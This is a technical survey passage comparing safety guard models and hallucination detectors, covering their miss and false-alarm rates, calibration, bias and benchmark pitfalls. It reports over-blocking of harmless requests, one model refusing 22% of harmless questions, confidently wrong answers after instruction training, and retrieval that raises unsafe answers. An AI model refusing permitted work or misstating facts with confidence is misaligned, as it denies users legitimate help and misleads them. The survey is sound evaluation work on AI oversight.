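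*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) included harder cases. To compare guards, Hu took about 200 items from each of six older datasets. The items were requests, answers or statements, and half were harmful.

| System | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
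| Average of six general-purpose models | 18.2% | 32.9% |

WildGuard's miss rate was similar in both tests, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 13.1%. Even these figures may overstate how well WildGuard and Aegis perform, because their training data overlapped with part of the test. ShieldGemma was at a disadvantage because its policy covers only four types of harm.

The third comparison, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 filters on 5,000 answers in English and Chinese. The best, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. F1 scores ranged from 34.7% to 86.1%. Because 45% of the answers were unsafe, a filter that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 62%, and four of the 18 filters scored lower than that. Three language models set most of the labels by majority vote, so the filters may have been right in some of the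 cases counted as errors.

### How the ranking changes with the dataset

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on the same datasets. The table gives the F1 scores of four guards, with their rank among the 13 in brackets. The first dataset tests guards on text without an answer, and the other three test them on answers.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
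| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.1 (1st) | 67.8 (11th) | 88.6 (9th) | 90.4 (5th) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 68.3 (9th) | 86.7 (1st) | 89.6 (6th) | 91.6 (4th) |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 75.1 (4th) | 82.2 (5th) | 93.0 (1st) | 92.8 (2nd) |
| WildGuard 7B | 72.6 (7th) | 84.1 (4th) | 92.4 (2nd) | 94.7 (1st) |

A different filter scored highest on each dataset. Across six datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the highest average score, 84.9, and WildGuard was second with 84.8. That gap is too small to mean much, especially since LLaDA-Guard's developers ran the test.

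One reason for the changes is that each dataset reflects its own definition of harm, and a guard does best on the definition it learned. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results for the same guard trained on different datasets of requests. On the ToxicChat test, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 and the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 69.3. On the WildGuardMix test, the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 88.9 and the version trained on ToxicChat scored 73.8. Training on the matching dataset raised the score by about 15 points on each test.

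The F1 score of OpenAI's moderation service varied even more in the same comparison, from 61.4 on ToxicChat to 37.8 on Aegis 2.0 and 12.1 on WildGuardMix. Islam and colleagues took many of their comparison figures from earlier work, so these scores may be for an older version of the service.

False-alarm rates alone also vary widely between tests. In *ExpGuard* (2026), one version of the Aegis guard flagged between 22.5% and 54.7% of harmless answers, depending on which of five datasets they came from. ShieldGemma's 2B version flagged no harmless answers and missed most harmful ones in Waibl and colleagues' test, but Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. Differences in the instructions or threshold used in each test are a likely cause. A developer choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on a few hundred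 of the product's own conversations than from a published ranking.

### Harmless text with alarming words

A filter that reacts to words such as "kill" or "bomb" can score well on ordinary tests and still annoy users. XSTest tests for this fault by mixing harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are dangerous. PHTest contains only harmless requests, such as how to kill a mosquito, so every request a filter flags is a false alarm.

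In Lek and colleagues' comparison of 13 guards, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of the requests in PHTest, a test of over-blocking. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, Qwen3Guard 8B 20%, WildGuard 23% and Granite Guardian 2B 72%. ShieldGemma 27B had the lowest rate, 2%, but its F1 on BeaverTails was only 28.5, which suggests that it seldom flagged anything. WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, which also tests over-blocking, so doing well on one such test does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate on another.

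General-purpose models used as filters vary even more. On XSTest, the six that Hu tested flagged between 9% and 97% of the harmless requests. The 97% came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer (A) for "flag" or (B) for "do not flag". Swapping the two letters cut this rate to 33%, while keeping the original letters but rewording the instructions cut it to 49%. Anyone who uses a general-purpose model as a filter therefore needs to test the exact prompt, because small changes to it can affect the results more than the choice of model.

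### Whether a guard's confidence is reliable

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. It is calculated by grouping verdicts with similar confidence, finding the gap in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. LLaDA-Guard's error was 0.0875, meaning its confidence was off by about 9 percentage points on average, and Qwen3Guard's was 0.1384, or about 14 points. In Hu's test, the four guards' errors ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205.

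All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and Hu largely corrected this by adjusting the temperature. The calculation is the same as in text generation, but uses the scores for "flag" and "do not flag". A gap of 4 between those scores gives a confidence of 98%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 reduces the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. They changed no verdicts, because the same option still had the higher score.

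Better calibration makes it easier to set a meaningful threshold, but choosing which cases people should review, like choosing when to abstain, depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu estimated the effect of having people review the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the other half was 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 13.6% on all items, and 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B, compared with 32.2%.

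### Who bears the errors

A filter's average error rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. Research in the late 2010s found that toxicity classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, and gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named a minority group.

None of the 2026 comparisons described here measures errors on dialect, a gap Hu lists as a limitation, so they cannot show whether the newer guards have the same fault. The newer guards could, because they also learn from labelled examples, and an annotator who misreads a dialect can pass the error on.

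Newer evidence covers text about minority groups. ToxiGen, one of Hu's datasets, consists of statements about such groups, while ToxiChat consists of online conversations on more varied subjects. Five of the six general-purpose models flagged harmless text more often in ToxiGen than in ToxiChat. Gemma 2 9B flagged 33% of the harmless text in ToxiGen and 7% in ToxiChat, and Mistral 7B flagged 61% and 27%. Mistral wrongly flagged a sentence that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing.

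OLMo was the exception, flagging only 1% of harmless ToxiGen statements but missing 72% of the hateful ones. One that it missed, "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", contains no slur. Both kinds of error can hurt members of these groups, because a filter may block what they write about themselves or let through attacks on them. Hu does not break the results down by group or report the four guards' error rates on ToxiGen alone.

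Guards have trouble with hate speech too. Of the 11 categories of harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 4 both missed hate speech most often. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of it and Llama Guard 4 only 42%.

The evidence is mixed on whether guards perform worse in languages other than English. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from a chip developer that also built a guard, compared six systems on English answers and on answers in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Every system's F1 was lower in the other languages, by 1.2 to 8.0 points. In Wu and colleagues' test, however, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese answers than on English ones. The Chinese set may have contained a larger share of unsafe text, which would raise F1 even if the guards judged both languages equally well. All these languages are widely used online, so the results may not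 hold for languages with much less text to train on, where larger gaps would be unsurprising.

### Screening the request or the answer

A system can screen the user's request, the model's answer or both. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that screening only the request causes many needless refusals, because a harmful request often leads to a harmless answer. The model may decline or warn the user about the law and the risks, but a filter on requests runs before the model has either complied or declined. Such a filter can also block innocent questions that contain alarming words. For example, it may flag a question about killing mosquitoes even if the answer would only discuss window screens and insect repellent.

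Li and Zhan studied models that take both images and text, but their reasoning applies equally to text-only models. It depends on the model handling many risky requests well without help. If the model complied with nearly all of them, screening requests would block mostly the same conversations, and the model wouldn't have to generate answers first.

Answers can also be easier to judge than requests. Waibl and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a filter, and it caught 64.6% of harmful requests and 92.1% of harmful answers. Llama Guard 4 also did better on answers (82.3%) than on requests (70.4%), but OpenAI's service did worse (69.9% against 74.1%). The sets of requests and answers were closely matched, though the answers did not include hate speech.

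Most guards take the request as input along with the answer, because an answer like "yes, that would work" can't be judged by itself. But an alarming request can sway the verdict on a harmless answer. Lek and colleagues found that the request changed WildGuard's verdict in this way in about 30% of cases and LLaDA-Guard's in 6%. A guard that relies heavily on the request loses some of the benefit of screening the answer.

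### What these benchmarks cannot measure

Every error rate depends on the labels being right, but people disagree about what is harmful. Test designers often remove the disputed cases. For example, annotators rated ToxiGen's statements for toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped those that scored 3. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the kind of text a filter is most likely to misclassify.

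Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from the Aegis dataset and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed closely with each other (0.91) but less well with the dataset's labels (0.68 and 0.61). A guard that followed the same policy as those models would appear to make errors on this dataset, even if its verdicts were reasonable.

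Synthetic text can also distort results. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other system, but an uncensored model from the same family had written some of those requests. After the researchers had another model reword them, Ministral's detection rate dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

Test sets also contain far more harmful text than most products encounter, which inflates precision and can reverse the ranking of two filters. On Hu's test, where half the items were harmful, WildGuard was wrong on 12% of items and Llama Guard 3 on about 20%. If only 1% of items were harmful and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, WildGuard would be wrong on 13% and Llama Guard 3 on 5%. Llama Guard 3 would still miss a third of the harmful text, so WildGuard would remain the better choice if a miss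 did more than about 35 times as much damage as a false alarm. Filters also become much less reliable when people disguise harmful text.

These tests also do not measure whether an answer is true. Waibl and colleagues did not check the facts in their harmful answers, because a filter is meant to recognise harmful intent and content. If a chatbot politely gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, a toxicity filter that lets the answer through has worked correctly.

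## Benchmark tests of checks for unsupported answers

A system has to check what an answer claims to catch a wrong refund deadline. One kind of check compares the answer with its source documents, another asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree, and a third examines the network's internal activity. On errors that models made naturally, the better document-based checks caught about 70% to 90% of faulty answers, but they also wrongly flagged from a tenth to more than a third of the good ones. Checks based on disagreement did much worse, because models often repeat the same mistake.

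### Comparing each claim with the source

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a groundedness check that splits an answer into claims and gives each one a verdict. In a shortened version of their example, a company's documents describe a 14-day free trial that is open only to new users and requires them to verify their identity before it starts. A chatbot tells a customer that the trial lasts 14 days, requires no verification and includes priority email support.

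| Claim | What the documents contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial lasts 14 days | The same length | Supported |
| No verification is required | A rule that users must verify their identity | Contradicted |
| The trial includes priority email support | Nothing about email support | Unsupported |

One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough for the check to flag the whole answer, so a system that blocks flagged answers would also withhold the correct trial length.

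A language model, by default GPT-4o mini, splits the answer into claims without seeing the source, so the source can't influence their wording. The model then checks each claim against overlapping 25-sentence blocks of the source, and again against the full text. The second check helps when the evidence is scattered, and on one test set it raised the share of hallucinated answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%.

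Flagging a whole answer because of a single claim makes false alarms more likely for long answers, as does checking a streamed answer after every sentence.

### Measuring disagreement

When no trusted source is available, a system can look for signs that the model is guessing. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. The system samples several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives the formula as

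SE = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If six of ten answers name one person, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is about 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The system flags the question when the entropy is above a threshold.

This score measures consistency, not faithfulness or factual accuracy. A model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Varied answers can all be correct, as with a test question about how many people sit on a criminal jury. Its accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

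### Reading internal activity

As a network processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) averages the activations for an answer's most important tokens, measures how far the result lies from a vector representing the documents, and flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold. This check took under a millisecond, while asking GPT-4o to judge the answer took about five seconds.

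Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, break the activations into simpler features and train a small classifier on those most closely associated with hallucination. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't provide. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) avoids this requirement by reading the activations of a separate open model.

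### Results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is the standard test of these checks. Its test set has 900 pairs of documents and answers for each of three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and turning data into text (*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The answers come from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the test may not reflect the subtler errors of current ones.

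Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a version of Llama 2 13B to detect hallucinated answers. It caught 740 of 943 (78.5%) and wrongly flagged 176 of 1,757 good answers (10%). These results come from the best of five training runs. Three others scored nearly as well, and one produced unusable output.

The original labels miss many errors. When annotators re-examined 408 of the answers for a version called RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then relabelled almost the full test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as before. They report precision but not false-alarm rates, so the rates below are estimates that assume about 1,570 of the 2,675 answers were hallucinated.

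| Check | Hallucinated answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 99.2% | 72% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 92.0% | 37% |
| Vectara, a commercial scoring service | 60.8% | 10% |
| LettuceDetect, trained to mark unsupported words | 54.5% | 8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten other samples | 16.7% | 0% |

RT4CHART had the highest F1 score, but much of its advantage came with more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, the version with GPT-4o mini would catch 92 of them and flag about 330 good answers. Its developers also made the new labels, starting from cases where a language model disagreed with the old ones. This approach may favour a check that relies on a language model. On RAGTruth++, the same version caught 71.8% of hallucinated answers, while Vectara caught 26.9%.

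Reading activations also worked better than measuring disagreement. On answers from Llama 2 13B, Xiong and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 83% for their method and 58% for SelfCheckGPT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of good answers passed, so random guessing would score 50%.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested several checks on the same sentences. Bouke's own method measures how much less likely a sentence becomes when the documents are removed from the prompt, on the theory that an unsupported sentence's likelihood should barely change. The scores are AUROCs, which here mean the chance that a check rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one.

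| Check | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore, a trained fact-checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Bouke's method, simplest version | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

Every check did worst on RAGBench. For Bouke's method, one reason is that a model can often produce a short factual answer from memory, so removing the documents changes little. RAGBench also has the longest documents, and Bouke had to cut about a quarter of them short.

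Checking citations in legal writing is harder still because the checker must first find the source. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. About a fifth of the court opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

#### Repairing flagged answers

A system can try to repair a flagged answer instead of blocking it. One summary in the test by Mulakkayala and colleagues included the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Across 916 flagged answers, deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%, but deletion removed more of the unsupported content.

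The claim-by-claim check behind these repairs caught 86% of unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of supported ones. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. The experiment didn't measure whether the edited answers were still useful.

The repairs were also difficult to judge. Human annotators had found errors in 81% of the original answers, but three language models used as judges estimated between 91% and 99%. For the rewritten answers, the models' estimates ranged from 65% to 98%. All three ranked deletion above rewriting, so their ratings are better evidence of which repair removes more errors than of how many errors remain.

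### How the test errors were made

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, distinguishes natural errors, which models make while doing the task, from synthetic ones, which researchers create on purpose. Semi-natural errors fall between the two. Researchers provoke these, for example by withholding the document needed to answer a question. A check that does well on synthetic errors may not do as well on natural ones.

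In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), a trained detector had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors came from prompting a model to hallucinate. The same detector scored 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, the researchers' own set of natural errors. TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents, which makes errors harder to find.

Swapping answers between questions makes the test even easier. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested checks that compare the embeddings of an answer and its source. These checks raised no false alarms in the test with swapped answers, which were usually about a different subject. HaluEval was easy for a trained detector, but the embedding checks flagged every good answer in it, because its false answers stay on topic and change only a detail.

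The *LatentAudit* results need the same caution. The paper's main test replaced the original documents with contradictory ones, and its method had an AUROC of 0.942 on medical questions, close to GPT-4o's 0.948. In a further test on questions that combine several facts, the method separated supported answers from contradicted ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of about 0.99. The scores fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 for three of the models when the documents were on topic but only partly supported the answer. Retrieval often supplies such documents, as the experiments on insufficient context showed.

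### Confident errors

A check based on uncertainty can work only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox*, published in September 2026, measured how often models are confident in wrong answers. It compared five base models (Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) with versions trained further to follow instructions. The models answered 22,267 short factual questions at temperature 0, without documents. The study counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the average probability (geometric mean) of its tokens was at least 0.95.

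The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the instruction-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The number rose sharply for all five models, but the exact increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the paper reports a 35-fold rise in one comparison and a 10-fold rise in another. Removing the chat formatting from the prompts reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

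The study also followed Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the intermediate versions. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that training on pairs keeps rewarding a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has not learned the fact.

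Confident errors pass a confidence threshold by definition. Sampling more answers seldom helps, because most samples repeat the same false name. They form a single group with an entropy of zero, like the samples for a question the model reliably answers correctly. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-trained ones, barely better than chance.

#### Five mitigation approaches

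*The Alignment Paradox* tested five published approaches on 4,422 questions, split evenly between those the model got confidently wrong and those it got confidently right. Two approaches used prompts, one telling the model to admit uncertainty and the other telling it to review its own answer. A third sampled five answers and abstained if fewer than 60% agreed. The fourth, a decoding method called DoLa, adjusted the final layer's token scores using those from an earlier layer. The fifth, an entropy threshold, made the model abstain when its token probabilities were too spread out.

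The study required each approach to keep at least 97% of the right answers. Within that limit, the best approach removed only about 5% to 8% of confident errors, depending on the model. The table compares this with the errors that disappeared when the model answered again, and with a stricter entropy threshold that kept less than 97% of the right answers.

| Model | Errors removed with no mitigation | Errors removed by the best approach within the limit | Errors removed by the stricter threshold | Right answers kept by the stricter threshold |
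|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 8.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 7.4% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.5% | 4.8% | 65.1% | 53.5% |

The result depends heavily on the 97% limit. About 75% of Mistral's confident answers were right, so for every 1,000 of them, the stricter threshold would remove about 107 wrong answers and 123 right ones. That trade-off might be acceptable for questions about drug doses but not for a general chatbot. Some approaches removed too many right answers for almost any purpose. For example, asking Tülu 3 to review its answers removed 99.5% of its confident errors but also 98.1% of its right answers.

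These percentages apply only to confident errors, and all the models were fairly small. Most importantly, none of the five approaches compared the answer with a document. A groundedness check can still flag a confident falsehood if the source contradicts it or contains nothing to support it.

A model's activations may reveal some errors that its answers don't. Classifiers trained on activations from the middle and later layers of Mistral-7B separated confident errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.82. That is much better than semantic entropy, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that acting on such a signal would still mean losing many right answers.

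The study's own remedy limits how far the gap between preferred and rejected answers can grow during training. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with this method and 2,409 with standard training. It had made 1,615 before this training, so the remedy mostly kept errors from increasing.

#### Evidence from larger models

*From Tokens to Semantics* found similar failures in Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models, the newest being GPT-5.4. Depending on the test set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

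Part of the problem is that the system groups answers with similar embeddings as having the same meaning, and changing one figure in a financial summary barely alters the embedding. A version that used the degree of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC on those summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. Some errors that seem consistent across answers may therefore differ in details that the grouping misses. The test sets had 30 to 200 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

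### The conflict with low temperature

Measuring disagreement between answers requires varied samples, and a low temperature reduces that variety. At T = 0 the answers are nearly identical, so semantic entropy is close to zero whether they are right or wrong. In *HACK* (2025), more hallucinations looked certain when Mistral models were sampled at T = 0.5 than at T = 1.

A developer can avoid the conflict by using two temperatures. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer under test at 0.1 and the comparison samples at 1.0. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with the main answer at zero. The user still gets a repeatable answer, but the system must generate several others. This does not work on the newer models that ignore or reject a custom temperature.

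Once the sampled answers differ, raising the temperature further does not reliably improve detection. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy for a small Llama model was about 0.82 at T = 0.6, 0.83 at 0.8 and 0.82 at 1.0. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested classifiers that combine disagreement with token probabilities. Between T = 0.5 and 1.2, their average AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several facts. For Mistral's confident errors, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the AUROC of an agreement check only from 0.535 to 0.548.

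Temperature affects other kinds of check differently. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) found that detectors that use a model's attention patterns, which reflect how it weighs earlier tokens, were more accurate on answers generated at higher temperatures. The errors may have been easier to recognise, so this is not a good reason to raise the temperature in a product. Checks that use token probabilities depend less on the setting. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that modern software can report the probabilities from before the temperature is applied. A developer can then measure the model's uncertainty even in an answer generated at a low temperature, though a confident error will still show very little.

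## Experiments that combine the methods

Developers often use several of these methods at once, and testing one method alone does not show how much it adds to the others. Ablations can measure this. In two small ablations from 2026, a plain instruction in the prompt produced most of the measurable effect, and the layers added to it contributed little. Combining methods can also cause new problems. Retrieval makes many models more likely to answer harmful questions, and retrieved text can change a guard model's verdict.

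### Adding a gate to an instruction

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, a gate that blocks doubtful answers, and the two together. Ten of the 50 questions came with text that contained the answer. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain. Some of these had no useful text or only a related passage, some had two contradictory sources, and some were unanswerable but worded to press the model for a confident reply.

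The gate calculates a score from three signals:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P is the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a rephrased version. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

| Hallucination rate | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
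|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction alone eliminated hallucination in the two stronger of the three models, so the gate had none left to prevent. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions. That could easily be chance, because the models sampled their answers at T = 0.7. The results for the two stronger models contradict Hintsanen's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms.

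The instruction led GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to refuse one each of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone refused none. Adding the gate could not undo these refusals, because the combined system abstains whenever either part does. With only ten questions, each model's true rate of needless refusals could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The gate was weak when evidence conflicted. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o still hallucinated on seven of the ten such questions, picking one source's answer and repeating it consistently. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Even if all three occurred in the same case, the score would be 0.54, just under the threshold. Semantic entropy also fails when a model repeats a mistake.

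The gate did better in a further test of 100 questions with no supporting text. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The instruction alone made both stronger models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. Adding the gate raised that to 100. The test favours the gate, because C is always zero when there is no text, and a system that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Still, the result suggests that a gate can be a useful backstop for a model that follows instructions poorly.

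The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question. Like other checks that compare sampled answers, the gate would work less well at a temperature of 0.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), an ablation study of a system that checks scientific claims against evidence, also found that abstention was the most important component. Without it, the system had to answer every query, and the paper concludes that abstention is the system's main way of controlling error.

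### Five layers for rewriting résumés

*Grounded Optimization* tests a larger combination of methods on a task in which the user's document is the source. A model rewrites 25 synthetic résumés to match job advertisements, and five layers are meant to stop it from inventing experience. One layer is a set of prompt rules against changing employers, qualifications or the number of bullet points. Another puts the release dates of technologies in the prompt, so that the model does not credit someone with using software before it existed. After the rewrite, software restores the original text if the model has added a cloud provider to a job description, and it requests another attempt if bullet points are missing. Finally, a separate language model accepts or rejects the result.

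At T = 0, GPT-4.1 nano made 62 detected errors without these layers and 3 with all five, a reduction of 95%. At T = 1, the reduction was 87%. However, much of the reduction follows automatically from how the errors are counted. Of the 62 errors, 55 were references to the wrong cloud provider, such as Microsoft's Azure in a job that used only Amazon's AWS. The program that counts these errors uses the same rule as the layer that removes them, and the layer restores the original text before the count, so the count with that layer is always zero. Both could miss a cloud service that isn't on the rule's list of 257.

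The last two columns of the table leave out this type of error.

| Temperature | All errors, no layers | All errors, five layers | Other errors, no layers | Other errors, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 62 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| T = 0.3 | 53 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| T = 0.7 | 43 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| T = 1 | 45 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The remaining errors fell by between 33% and 57%. The counts are very small, and some of the errors may be false alarms. Two of the three errors left at T = 0 were reworded job titles, such as "Lead Data Analyst" for "Senior Data Analyst".

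The ablation at T = 0 is more informative than the headline figures. The prompt rules alone eliminated all 62 errors. The shared rule cannot explain this result, because the layer that restores the original text was switched off. Configurations with more layers had two to four errors, probably because of chance and the false alarms. The paper argues that the extra layers become necessary at higher temperatures and with weaker models. But the experiments in those conditions compared only the full stack with no layers. Without a test of the prompt rules alone, they cannot show what the other four layers added.

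### When gains overlap

In a much larger study, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested 450 configurations of retrieval systems. They measured the effects of individual components, then compared the sum of those effects with the effect of using the components together.

Search quality was measured by how well the system ranked relevant documents in its top ten results. The three best changes together were predicted to improve it by 47%, but the combined system improved by only 17%. One likely reason is that two of the changes, reranking and switching off a step that favours varied passages, have partly the same effect. Faithfulness improved by 32%, close to the predicted 28%. Better search did not reliably make answers more faithful, and the correlation between search quality and faithfulness across matched configurations was −0.01.

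Levy and colleagues also compared four complete systems. Two of them, Balanced and Max-Reliable, check and revise their answers up to three times, while the other two answer directly.

| System | Search quality (0 to 1) | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 seconds |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 seconds |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 seconds |
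| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 seconds |

Balanced was considerably more faithful than Standard but took more than twice as long. Max-Reliable took longer still and scored only 0.005 higher than Balanced, which is less than the variation between runs. The systems also used different answer prompts, so the improvement may not be due entirely to checking.

Some checks made answers worse. In a separate test, answers were most faithful with the hallucination and answer-quality gates turned off. When a gate flagged an answer, the system refined its evidence and tried again, but the refining sometimes removed passages that the answer needed. In one case, it discarded 14 of 15 chunks. A check's effect therefore depends on both its error rates and what the system does after it flags an answer.

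GPT-5.1 both wrote and graded the answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 graded 220 examples with the same instructions, its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5.1's (0.44), so small differences in faithfulness scores mean little.

### Retrieval and harmful questions

Adding retrieval to make answers more accurate can make them less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia, and used a guard model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the answers. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

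Harmful documents explain only part of this increase, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question. The next table breaks down the unsafe-answer rates by what the search returned.

| Model | No retrieval | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
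| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents sharply raised the risk of unsafe answers for every model in the table. But because such documents were rare, about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest model, while Zephyr was already so unsafe that harmless documents made little difference. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading, because it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. This suggests that it was poor at using documents rather than careful.

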